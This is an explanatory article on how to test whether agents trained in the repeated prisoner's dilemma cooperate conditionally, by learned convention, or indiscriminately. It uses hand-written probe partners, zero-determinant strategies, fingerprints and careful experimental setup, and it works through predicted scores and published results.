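# How to Test Whether a Trained Agent Cooperates Conditionally, by Convention or Indiscriminately

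## What a high cooperation score between training partners leaves undecided

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by acting in a shared environment. Much of its research on cooperation uses games in which each agent can gain at the other's expense, but both end up worse off if both try. A common experiment trains two agents together and reports how often they cooperate. If they always cooperate, they may be reciprocating, following a habit peculiar to the pair, or cooperating with anyone. These are different dispositions, where "disposition" means the pattern of an agent's responses across partners and histories and implies nothing about motive. Experimenters have to change the partner to tell them apart, as the simplest game of this kind shows.

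### The game and its strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Game theorists write these as T = 5 (temptation), R = 3 (reward), P = 1 (punishment) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Defecting earns more points in a given round whatever the other player does, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators would. Players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 points per round, which is also less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

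Repeating the game lets a player retaliate against a defection in a later round, but this changes the incentives only if the players don't know which round is the last. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why. Nobody can retaliate after a known last round, so both players should defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore give the game a fixed chance of continuing after every round, or discount future payoffs by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which has much the same effect. The ten-round scores below come from stretches of such a game.

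A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a move. An agent that remembers one round can find itself in four situations: CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own last move written first. Its policy is then an opening move plus a response to each situation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes the four responses as probabilities of cooperating, so that tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). With definite moves in place of probabilities, the best-known strategies look like this:

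| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | D | C | D | C | D |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects. In this one-round version, it also always defects after its own first defection, a rule some definitions omit. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

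### Thirty points each

When any two of the first four strategies play each other, including two copies of the same strategy, both players open with C. All four strategies cooperate in situation CC, so both players cooperate in every round and have 30 points each after ten rounds. The full logs of moves are also identical across these pairings, so neither the scores nor the logs can be used to tell the four strategies apart.

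The log shows only the opening move and the response to CC. The responses to CD, DC and DD could each be C or D, so eight policies fit the log equally well. The number grows very quickly with longer memory. Nowak counts 65,536 deterministic policies for agents that remember two rounds. Half of them, 32,768, cooperate after two rounds of mutual cooperation, so any of these would keep a cooperating pair cooperating indefinitely. Nobody has a useful count for a neural network that takes in the whole history.

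Low scores are ambiguous in the same way. Two suspicious tit-for-tat players copy each other's defections and score 10 points each, the same as two always-defect players. But a suspicious tit-for-tat player would start cooperating after one cooperative move from a new partner.

Researchers routinely produce records of this sort because they usually train such agents through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself or against the partners it learned alongside. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies the purest form of self-play, where both players draw their moves from the same policy, so the partner shares any peculiarity the agent has.

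### What each disposition predicts for a new partner

Conditional cooperation depends on whether the partner cooperates, whatever form the partner's cooperation takes. A conditional cooperator should keep cooperating when a cooperative stranger replaces its training partner, and should withdraw at least some cooperation when the stranger defects. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all qualify, though they differ considerably in how they withdraw cooperation. For example, win-stay lose-shift goes back to cooperating every other round against a partner that always defects.

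An agent that cooperates indiscriminately keeps cooperating whatever its partner does and whoever its partner is. The pure case is the always-cooperate strategy. Replacing a cooperative partner with a defecting one should not change the agent's moves.

Conventional cooperation depends on the partner following a particular pattern or signal that the agent learned in training. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analyses a convention as a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect others to follow it, and where a different regularity would have worked if everyone had followed that instead. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) makes a similar condition central to social norms. People prefer to follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and to think that they should.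 Trained agents may have no expectations in either sense, but their conventional cooperation has the same structure. It depends on what others do, and it settled on one of several workable patterns more or less by accident.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores best whatever the other player does, so there is nothing to coordinate. The repeated game is closer to a coordination problem. As García and van Veelen point out, it has infinitely many equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). These range from constant defection to constant cooperation, so a pair has to arrive at the same one. Suppose two agents learn to defect in the first round and to cooperate afterwards only if their partner also defected in that round. Paired with each other, they score 28 each over ten rounds. But they always defect against a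 stranger that opens by cooperating, even one that would have cooperated throughout. If a log contains no defection, the agents cannot have used their moves as this kind of signal, and a convention would have to depend on something else they can observe, such as a route through a grid world, a price level or a form of words.

A high score can also come from opportunists, which cooperate only where defecting would lower their own payoff. An opportunist behaves like a reciprocator with a partner that retaliates, so two opportunists that punish each other's defections can have a perfect cooperation record. Unlike tit-for-tat, an opportunist exploits a partner that never retaliates. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, saw a mild tendency of this kind evolve. Under Axelrod's payoffs, their simulated populations settled at a probability of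 about 0.91, rather than 1, of cooperating after mutual cooperation, because an occasional defection raised a player's score against partners that always cooperate in that situation.

### Why training does not settle the matter

There are two reasons to doubt that an agent that has learned to cooperate will also have learned a sensible response to defection.

Reciprocators and unconditional cooperators earn the same when nobody defects. Toupo and colleagues calculate the payoffs in a population where a share x plays always-defect, a share y plays tit-for-tat and the rest play always-cooperate, with games so long that the opening round doesn't matter. Tit-for-tat earns 3 − 2x per round on average and always-cooperate earns 3 − 3x, so tit-for-tat's advantage is x, the share of defectors. With no defectors, the advantage is zero and selection favors neither strategy. The mix of the two can then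 drift at random. In García and Traulsen (2025), *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a simulated population of 20 spent much of its time drifting along this "neutral edge".

Small disturbances can weaken reciprocity further. If tit-for-tat's payoff falls by c, for example because it has to keep track of the partner, its advantage becomes x − c, and always-cooperate gains ground whenever the share of defectors, x, is below c. Mistakes also favor always-cooperate. One accidental defection sends two tit-for-tat players into alternating retaliation at 2.5 points a round, while two always-cooperate players keep earning 3. The drift toward always-cooperate goes unnoticed until a defector appears. By Toupo and colleagues' formulas, a rare defector earns 5 − 4y, where y is the share of the population that reciprocates, and this exceeds the cooperators' 3 once y falls below half.

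In Nowak's simulations, cooperation typically broke down because reciprocators became too lenient. But in a population of 1,000 under strong selection, with mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, cooperation lasted nearly all the time, because mutation maintained a diverse mix of strategies, which slowed the drift towards always-cooperate. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative spells. So whether neutrality holds depends on which partners the training process supplies. Two agents that meet only each other and have stopped defecting provide almost none of the diversity that slowed the drift.

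The other reason is that reward can shape an agent's response to a situation only when the agent gets to make that response. A situation is on-path if it arises when the agent plays with its training partners, and off-path if it doesn't. For a pair that always cooperates, CC is on-path and the other three situations are off-path.

Bertrand and colleagues provide an unusually clear example, although they don't draw this conclusion from it. Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each move in each situation and updates an estimate only after the agent has made that move in that situation. In the simplest version of the proof, the agents never explore and always take the move with the highest estimate. They start from mutual defection with a policy of always defecting. If the initial estimates for cooperating are high enough, the pair first learns to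 cooperate after mutual defection, then after mutual cooperation as well, and ends up playing win-stay lose-shift.

Both players use the same table and start in the same position, so they always make the same move, and CD and DC never arise. The entries for CD and DC therefore keep their starting values, and the final policy retaliates against a defector only because the initial policy defected everywhere. If those starting values had favoured cooperation, every move and reward would have been the same, but the final policy would have been always-cooperate.

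Practical training usually includes some exploration, and Bertrand and colleagues extend their proof to that case. If each player makes a random slip in 1% of rounds, a cooperating pair sees a one-sided slip in about 2% of rounds. That may be enough for a table with eight entries, but it is much less reassuring for a network that responds to long histories, because a persistent defector produces sequences that isolated slips almost never do. A network also shares its parameters across situations, so learning something else can shift its off-path responses.

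*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) considers agents that learn the best response in every situation, including off-path ones. It checks which of the sixteen deterministic policies that depend only on the previous round are best responses to themselves under that condition. Only always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can pass. Always-cooperate fails because the best response to it is to defect. Tit-for-tat generally fails because two copies alternate forever after a one-sided defection, and a player would do better to accept one retaliation and return to mutual cooperation.

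Thorough learning would therefore shorten the list of candidate strategies considerably, and with Axelrod's payoffs it would shorten it further. Defecting once against a win-stay lose-shift partner earns 5 points and then 1, while cooperating earns 3 and 3. The totals are equal, but the defector gets more of its points early, so any discounting favours defection. Win-stay lose-shift would need γ > 1, which is impossible, while grim trigger needs only γ > 1/2. An experimenter who finds a perfectly cooperative pair under these payoffs could conclude that both agents play grim trigger only by assuming that the agents had learned about situations they hardly ever met.

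Results from evolved agents give some idea of how weakly off-path responses can be constrained. Adami and colleagues ran 200 populations of 1,024 agents in the donation game, a version of the dilemma with a weaker temptation to defect. After 1.75 million generations, the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation was 1.0, with virtually no variance. The probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD averaged 0.27, 0.3 and 0.6 and varied widely. Mutation presumably kept some imperfect partners in the populations, so these situations did occur, yet selection constrained the responses to them only weakly.

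### What the same score can conceal

Off-path responses determine what happens once the partner changes. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both score 30 points in self-play. Against always-defect, an always-cooperate agent gets 0 in every round and its partner gets 5, while tit-for-tat gets 0 only in the first round and then defects too. Such differences can also affect whole populations. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) reports that when strategies could differ in how they answered moves outside the equilibrium, cooperation and defection could keep cycling at low mutation rates, whereas a simpler set of strategies settled down.

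The same problem arises with language models. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODE* that average scores in repeated games hide very different strategies. They tested open-weight models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that models tuned to follow instructions often showed "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that left them open to exploitation. A high cooperation rate with a friendly partner would not have revealed this weakness. These models are small by current standards, and the finding may not hold for larger ones.

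The opposite failure is an agent that cooperates perfectly with its training partners and with nobody else. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) built *Melting Pot 2.0*, a large suite of multi-agent test games, to address this problem. They warn that without tests on unfamiliar partners, researchers may mistake agents that have merely overfitted to one another's behaviour for socially capable ones. Simulated pricing agents have lost their coordination in this way when researchers gave them new partners. Such an agent isn't exploitable in the way always-cooperate is, and may defect against a stranger from the first round, but it can turn a partner willing to cooperate throughout into an opponent.

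## Choosing probe partners that separate the dispositions

An experimenter can write probe partners by hand, each following a rule chosen in advance. Each rule puts the agent in situations that its training partners may never have created. The experimenter keeps the agent's learning turned off while it plays.

An always-defect partner shows whether the agent's cooperation stops. An always-cooperate partner shows whether the agent exploits someone who never retaliates.

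Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate for as long as the agent does, so they show whether the prospect of retaliation keeps the agent cooperating. Tit-for-tat punishes a single defection for one round, while grim trigger punishes it for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates scores 30 against either partner. If it defects only in round 5, it scores 29 against tit-for-tat and 17 against grim trigger. An opportunist will cooperate with grim trigger if its discount factor γ is above 1/2, but with tit-for-tat only if γ is above 2/3. Between those values, its best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate defection and cooperation. An experimenter who uses only grim trigger could therefore miss an opportunist that tit-for-tat would expose.

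Suspicious tit-for-tat shows whether the agent can get past one unprovoked defection by a partner that is otherwise ready to cooperate. (A defection timed for the middle of a game may draw a different response.)

Some probe partners have to defect. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated a player that infers its partner's goals from the partner's moves. Over 20 interactions, it quickly recognised a selfish partner but had more trouble telling a reciprocator from an altruist. They illustrate why with an example. If Alice helps Bob after he has refused to help, she is probably an altruist. If she refuses him, she could be reciprocating or selfish, and Bob would have to cooperate to find out which.

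### Predicted scores over ten rounds

With Axelrod's payoffs, anyone can work out in advance what each strategy would do against each probe. The table gives the tested agent's score over ten rounds, with its cooperation rate in brackets.

| Agent under test | Always-defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 (100%) | 27 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
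| Tit-for-tat | 9 (10%) | 25 (50%) | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Grim trigger | 9 (10%) | 13 (10%) | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 (50%) | 18 (40%) | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Opportunist | 10 (0%) | 27 (100%) | 50 (0%) | 30 (100%) |
| First-round convention | 1 (90%) | 25 (90%) | 50 (0%) | 14 (0%) |

The opportunist here is idealized. It is patient and plays the most profitable reply to each partner from the first round. A real opportunist would have to learn whether each partner punishes defection. If it cooperated once, tried a defection and kept defecting when the partner didn't retaliate, it would score 48 against always-cooperate. The last row is the convention from the previous section, whose signal is a first-round defection.

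The column for suspicious tit-for-tat is the least obvious, so here are the moves behind two of its entries:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Its partner | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Points | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
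| Its partner | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Points | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat and its partner keep copying each other's previous move, so they never make the same move in the same round. Win-stay lose-shift settles into a three-round cycle. Grim trigger also starts with C and then D, as the other two strategies do, but it keeps defecting, so it scores 0, then 5, then 1 point in each of the next eight rounds.

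The two unconditional partners cannot separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both strategies score 30 against always-cooperate and 9 against always-defect. Of the four situations a one-round memory can register, the two strategies respond differently only to DC, where the agent has just defected and its partner has just cooperated. DC never occurs with the unconditional partners, because neither strategy defects against always-cooperate, and always-defect never cooperates. A suspicious tit-for-tat partner produces DC in round 2.

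Without always-cooperate among the probes, an experimenter can mistake an opportunist for a reciprocator such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-two-tats scores 8 (20% cooperation) against always-defect, 27 (100% cooperation) against suspicious tit-for-tat and 30 against tit-for-tat. The opportunist's results are nearly the same, and an experimenter using only those three probes could easily attribute the difference to slightly faster retaliation. Against always-cooperate, however, tit-for-two-tats scores 30 while the opportunist scores 50.

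Reciprocating probes alone have the opposite weakness, since they fail to detect indiscriminate cooperation. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger never defect against an agent that always cooperates. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects against it once, but an agent playing tit-for-two-tats also overlooks a single defection, so both agents score 27 against that probe. Only a partner that keeps defecting can separate them. The agent that always cooperates also scores higher against suspicious tit-for-tat than any of the three reciprocators in the table, so the score alone does not measure how well an agent reciprocates.

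An agent that follows the convention cooperates in 90% of rounds with a partner that always defects, because that partner gives the signal by accident, but never cooperates with a partner that always cooperates. An experimenter who tested it only with always-defect would mistake it for an indiscriminate cooperator, and one who used only always-cooperate would mistake it for an opportunist. Testing with tit-for-tat distinguishes it from an opportunist, because an opportunist cooperates with a partner that retaliates.

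If an agent remembers only one round and plays tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, pairing it with always-defect, always-cooperate and suspicious tit-for-tat reveals its whole policy. These partners can't reveal the whole policy of an agent that always cooperates, because no partner can bring about the outcomes in which it defects (DC and DD). To see what it does after those outcomes, the experimenter would have to force it to defect.

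Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, used almost this battery on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model since replaced by newer ones. They prompted the model to adopt various personas and had it play six-round games against always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. In the June 2023 version, "cooperative" personas clearly responded to their partner's behaviour: their odds of cooperating were 6.8 times as high with tit-for-tat as with suspicious tit-for-tat, and 6.3 times as high with always-cooperate. But in all three versions, these personas treated always-defect and suspicious tit-for-tat much alike, with no statistically significant difference. Phelps and Russell took this to mean that the personas were more forgiving of constant defectors than expected.

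The predicted cooperation rates are a reason for some caution about that reading. Over six rounds, an agent playing tit-for-tat would cooperate 17% of the time with always-defect and 50% with suspicious tit-for-tat. Grim trigger would cooperate 17% of the time with each, and always-cooperate 100% with each, so an agent that shows no gap could be either very unforgiving or very forgiving. Only its level of cooperation can distinguish the two. Pooling the partners makes strategies harder to tell apart. The cooperative personas cooperated 62% of the time across all four partners, between the 58% that grim trigger would produce and the 67% of tit-for-tat. "Altruistic" personas were easier to interpret because, in the November 2023 version, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, which is close to indiscriminate.

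### Partners that defect at random

A random partner defects with a set probability p in every round and ignores the agent's moves. It produces mixtures of cooperation and defection that none of the fixed rules would, and an opportunist that recognises it will defect throughout, because nothing the agent does can change what the partner does next. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used ten-round games with p set to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The expected cooperation rates of the four standard strategies under those settings are:

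| Agent under test | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 73% | 55% | 37% |
| Grim trigger | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 58% | 55% | 54% |

A partner that cooperates or defects by tossing a fair coin is a poor choice for separating tit-for-tat from win-stay lose-shift, because their average cooperation rates will be the same. Tit-for-tat's rate follows its partner's, while win-stay lose-shift's drifts towards 50% whatever the partner's rate, so both cooperate about half the time against this partner. An experimenter can still tell them apart by looking at the moves round by round.

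Ong and colleagues measured the "troublemaking" rate (defecting after the partner cooperated) only in games with always-cooperate, and the "exploitability" rate (cooperating when the partner defects) only in games with always-defect. They measured forgiveness and retaliation in games with the random partners. They tested Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. In its ordinary state, its median rates were 0 for exploitability, 1 for retaliation and 0 for forgiveness.

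An unforgiving reciprocator would produce these three numbers, but so would an agent that always defects. Telling them apart requires the troublemaking rate, which was above zero for the unmodified model, so retaliation alone cannot explain the results. When the experimenters adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more "agreeable", median troublemaking fell to 0 and forgiveness rose to 0.75, but exploitability also rose to 0.44.

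### Zero-determinant partners

The probes so far either ignore the agent or respond to it in some simple way. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a more powerful kind of partner, described in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. A zero-determinant strategy is a one-round-memory strategy whose player can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) writes the relation as

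s_X − O = χ(s_Y − O)

where s_X is the average score of the player using the strategy, s_Y is the other player's average, O is a baseline payoff and χ is called the extortion factor.

It may seem odd that one player can do this alone. The trick rests on simple bookkeeping. Write v for the share of rounds that the game spends in each situation, with the probe's move first, and p for the probe's probability of cooperating after each. Over a long game, the probe's cooperation rate comes out the same whether one counts from the first round or from the second. So

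v_CC(p_CC − 1) + v_CD(p_CD − 1) + v_DC·p_DC + v_DD·p_DD = 0

and this holds for every possible opponent. The designer now chooses the four probabilities so that the number multiplying each v is proportional to (X's payoff − O) − χ(Y's payoff − O) in that situation. The sum then turns into the relation above.

Jung and colleagues tested their five language models against four such partners, using settings from an earlier experiment on people. Their strong extortioner has O = 1 and χ = 3. The expression equals (3 − 1) − 3(3 − 1) = −4 after mutual cooperation, (0 − 1) − 3(5 − 1) = −13 after the probe cooperates and the agent defects, (5 − 1) − 3(0 − 1) = 7 after the reverse, and 0 after mutual defection. Dividing by 13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. With 1 added in the two cases where the probe cooperated, its probabilities of cooperating next are 9/13 (0.692), 0, 7/13 (0.538) and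 0, matching the published values.

*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) separates the two families by their baseline, O. An extortionate strategy sets O to the mutual-defection payoff, P, so the extortioner takes the larger share of anything the pair earns above P. A generous strategy sets O to the mutual-cooperation payoff, R, so its player bears the larger share of any shortfall below R. The strong generous partner of Jung and colleagues always cooperates after the agent cooperates. After the agent defects, the partner cooperates 18% of the time if it cooperated in that round and 36% of the time if it defected.

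The extortioner can separate a reciprocator from an opportunist, which always-defect cannot do. Nobody gains by cooperating with always-defect, so both stop. Against an extortioner, an agent scores more by cooperating than by defecting. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) cites Press and Dyson's point that the best reply is to cooperate always, which gives the extortioner more than R. Against the strong extortioner, an agent that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round and its partner about 3.7, while an agent that always defects gets 1. A patient opportunist should therefore cooperate despite the unequal payoffs. Over 30 rounds, tit-for-tat would cooperate in only about 7% of rounds, grim trigger in 3% and win-stay lose-shift in about 40%. All three would cooperate in every round with a generous partner.

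Jung and colleagues had each model play 50 games of 30 rounds with each partner, then subtracted its cooperation rate with the extortioners from its rate with the generous partners. A strict tit-for-tat player would score about 0.9. Qwen3-8B scored 0.53 and a small DeepSeek model 0.33. The other three were close to zero or below it, with gemma-3-12b at 0.07, Olmo-3-7B at 0.02 and Llama-3.1-8B at −0.12. Llama therefore cooperated somewhat more with the extortioners than with the generous partners.

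Jung and colleagues point out that a difference near zero can come from cooperating with everyone or from defecting against everyone, and the overall cooperation rate separates those. But a patient opportunist would also score zero, because full cooperation is its best reply to both kinds of partner. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports similar behavior in human subjects who knew that they were playing a computer. In a long enough game, they ended up cooperating at similar rates with extortionate and generous partners, which doesn't show that they could not tell the two apart. A game with always-cooperate would help here too, because the opportunist would defect.

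The enforced relation also depends on the game being long. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) shows that in finite games the main kinds of zero-determinant strategy exist only if the chance of another round is above some threshold. In a 30-round test the relation holds only roughly, so the agent's moves are better evidence than its final score. The paper also proves that the only other strategies that can enforce a linear relation are those that cooperate with a fixed probability regardless of history. The random partners of the previous section are of this kind.

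### Fingerprints

A critic could object to any hand-picked set of partners that other partners would have given different results. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) raise this objection to research on strategies in general, where results typically rest on a few somewhat arbitrary opponents. They instead used 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Daniel Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim had earlier proposed a different remedy in *Fingerprinting* (2008), replacing the list of partners with a continuous family of them.

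A strategy's fingerprint is its long-run average score against a noisy version of one probe, usually tit-for-tat, as a function of two noise levels, x and y. In each round the partner cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y, and otherwise does what tit-for-tat would do. The possible values of x and y form a triangle, and much of the usual battery of partners lies on its boundary. Plain tit-for-tat is at the corner where x and y are both 0, always-cooperate is at x = 1, always-defect is at y = 1, and the edge between the last two contains every random partner. The interior contains retaliating partners that make mistakes, which the usual battery leaves out.

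With Axelrod's payoffs, some fingerprints are short formulas. An always-cooperate agent scores 3(1 − y), because its partner defects only at random, with probability y. An always-defect agent scores 1 + 4x. Tit-for-tat scores (3x² + 5xy + y²)/(x + y)² when x and y are both above zero. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, always-cooperate scores 2.7, tit-for-tat 2.56, win-stay lose-shift 2.46 and always-defect 1.8.

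Identifying a strategy takes the whole surface. Wherever x equals y (and is above zero), tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift both score exactly 2.25. That line includes the fair-coin partner, which could not separate them by their cooperation rates either. Even the whole surface can fail to separate two strategies. If y is above zero, the partner sooner or later defects by accident and grim trigger never cooperates again, so its long-run score is the same as that of an agent that always defects. A ten-round game with tit-for-tat does separate those two, because grim trigger scores 30 points and the constant defector 14. Fingerprints are therefore useful alongside short games from a fresh start, but are a poor replacement for them. Nobody can derive the formula for a neural network, so the experimenter has to estimate the surface from play, one point at a time.

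### What no finite set of probes can exclude

No number of probe partners can rule out every other disposition the agent might have. Edward Moore proved the general result in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine and watch its outputs but cannot look inside. Moore showed that for any machine and any such experiment, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in others.

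Suppose the longest test game of the prisoner's dilemma lasts N rounds. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for N rounds and then always defects would produce the same record as one that plays tit-for-tat forever. A longer test would rule out that agent, but not one that switches after the longer test ends. To rule out all such agents, the experimenter needs to know how the agent works well enough to put a limit on what it can remember. If the network receives only each player's last move and keeps no internal memory, the experimenter only has to check the opening move and the response to each of the four possible pairs of last moves. A network that reads the whole history can in principle count rounds, so it could still switch after the test ends.

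Even a known limit on the agent's number of internal states may not make the test practical. An agent could cooperate until its partner plays one particular sequence of 20 moves from the start of the game, then defect forever. It would need only about 20 internal states, but there are more than a million such sequences, and testing one provides no information about the others. There is no obvious reason why training would produce such an agent by chance. But a convention also makes the agent's behavior depend on a particular signal, and a scripted stranger is unlikely to produce a long signal by chance.

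An experimenter can usually reset a trained agent and start again with another partner, which helps a good deal in telling dispositions apart. Moore distinguished experiments on a single machine from experiments on several copies in the same initial state, and the difference matters for an agent that plays grim trigger. Once its partner has defected, the agent behaves exactly like one that always defects, so no further play in that game can reveal that it was ever willing to cooperate.

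Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives an efficient method for reconstructing a finite machine exactly. Besides choosing inputs and seeing the results, the learner relies on a teacher who, whenever its current guess is wrong, supplies an input on which the guess fails. Nobody can do this for a sealed agent. Angluin's substitute is to draw test inputs at random, which guarantees only that, with high probability, the reconstruction is right for most inputs drawn from the same source. For a trained agent, that source is the mix of partners the experimenter chose, and the guarantee does not extend to partners outside it.

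## Running the tests and scoring the responses

The predicted scores in the previous section assume that the agent starts every game fresh and keeps the same policy throughout. The experimenter has to ensure both, and several common shortcuts make the predictions wrong.

### Setting up the games

The experimenter first freezes the policy by turning off learning and the random exploration that goes with it. Otherwise the agent adapts to the test, and its score reflects that adaptation as well as its training. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes an example from simulated markets, where charging a high price counts as cooperating and undercutting the other firm counts as defecting. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had moved trained pricing agents to new partners but left learning on. The agents' extra profits collapsed, then partly recovered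 over tens of thousands of further periods. An average over those periods would not describe the agents as they were at either the start or the end of the test.

Many policies give a probability for each move, so the experimenter also has to choose whether the agent samples from those probabilities or always takes the more likely move. This choice can change the result. For example, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner exploits it would look perfectly forgiving if it always took the more likely move.

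The experimenter must also choose the starting state. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's market, each agent sees only the two prices from the period before, so the first move requires an invented previous period. If those prices are random, a partner playing grim trigger treats the initial price as a defection and charges the competitive price from then on, exactly as a partner that always charges the competitive price would. We can't learn how an agent responds to punishment from seeing it play the same way against both, because it never had any cooperation to lose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided this by starting both players at the cooperative price. From there, 77% of their 2,048 agents undercut the grim partner within four periods and never went back to cooperating.

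Some networks carry an internal state from round to round. Before each test game, the experimenter should also reset this state to the value it had at the start of a training game. For a language model, the equivalent is a prompt that contains no earlier games.

The experimenter must also decide what the agent can know about the length of the game, since a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in it. In a ten-round game with a partner that always cooperates, an agent that plays tit-for-tat but defects in a known last round cooperates 90% of the time, the same as an agent that defects by mistake in one random round out of ten. The experimenter can either announce the length and analyse the last rounds separately, or end each game at random, as Anwar and Georgalos (2026) did in *Playing Against the Machine*. They had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with either another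 person or OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. They drew the game lengths in advance and used the same ones in every session, so that differences in length could not explain differences in cooperation. Hiding the length is less effective if the agent trained only on ten-round games, because a network with memory may have learned to count the rounds.

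The agent should meet its partners in random order, with its memory cleared after every game. Without a reset, a grim-trigger agent that has just faced an always-defect partner will keep defecting against an always-cooperate partner and score 50, the same as an opportunist. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2 before each game and did not tell it how many games there were or which one it was playing.

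A complete reset would make the order irrelevant, so randomising it is a precaution against anything the reset missed, including changes the experimenter can't control. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, collected their records of commercial language models over about five weeks. Two of the six model names they used had no date, so the provider could have replaced the model behind the name. An experimenter who ran all the always-defect games in the first week and all the tit-for-tat games in the last could mistake a model update for a response to the partner.

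Finally, the experimenter repeats the whole procedure on agents from separate training runs, each with its own random seed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs and compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the response that would have earned the most in that period. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.18 but ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, so a single run could have given a strongly negative or a strongly positive result. Playing more games with the same agent would not have revealed this variation. If half of all training runs produce agents that always retaliate and the other half produce agents that never do, a single run will give a retaliation rate of 0 or 1 however long the test. Twenty runs would give an average with a standard error of about 0.11.

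### The four response probabilities

To score a matrix game, the experimenter sorts the rounds by what happened in the round before and calculates how often the agent cooperated after each outcome. This gives four response probabilities: p(C|CC), p(C|CD), p(C|DC) and p(C|DD), with the agent's own previous move first. So p(C|CD) is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. The opening move has no previous round and needs its own entry. (Grid worlds usually have no single move that counts as cooperating, so experimenters there often score payoffs instead.)

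For example, consider the ten-round game between tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. In the nine rounds after the first, tit-for-tat defects all five times the previous round was CD and cooperates all four times it was DC. This gives p(C|CD) = 0 and p(C|DC) = 1. The responses to CC and DD can't be estimated from this game because those outcomes never occur.

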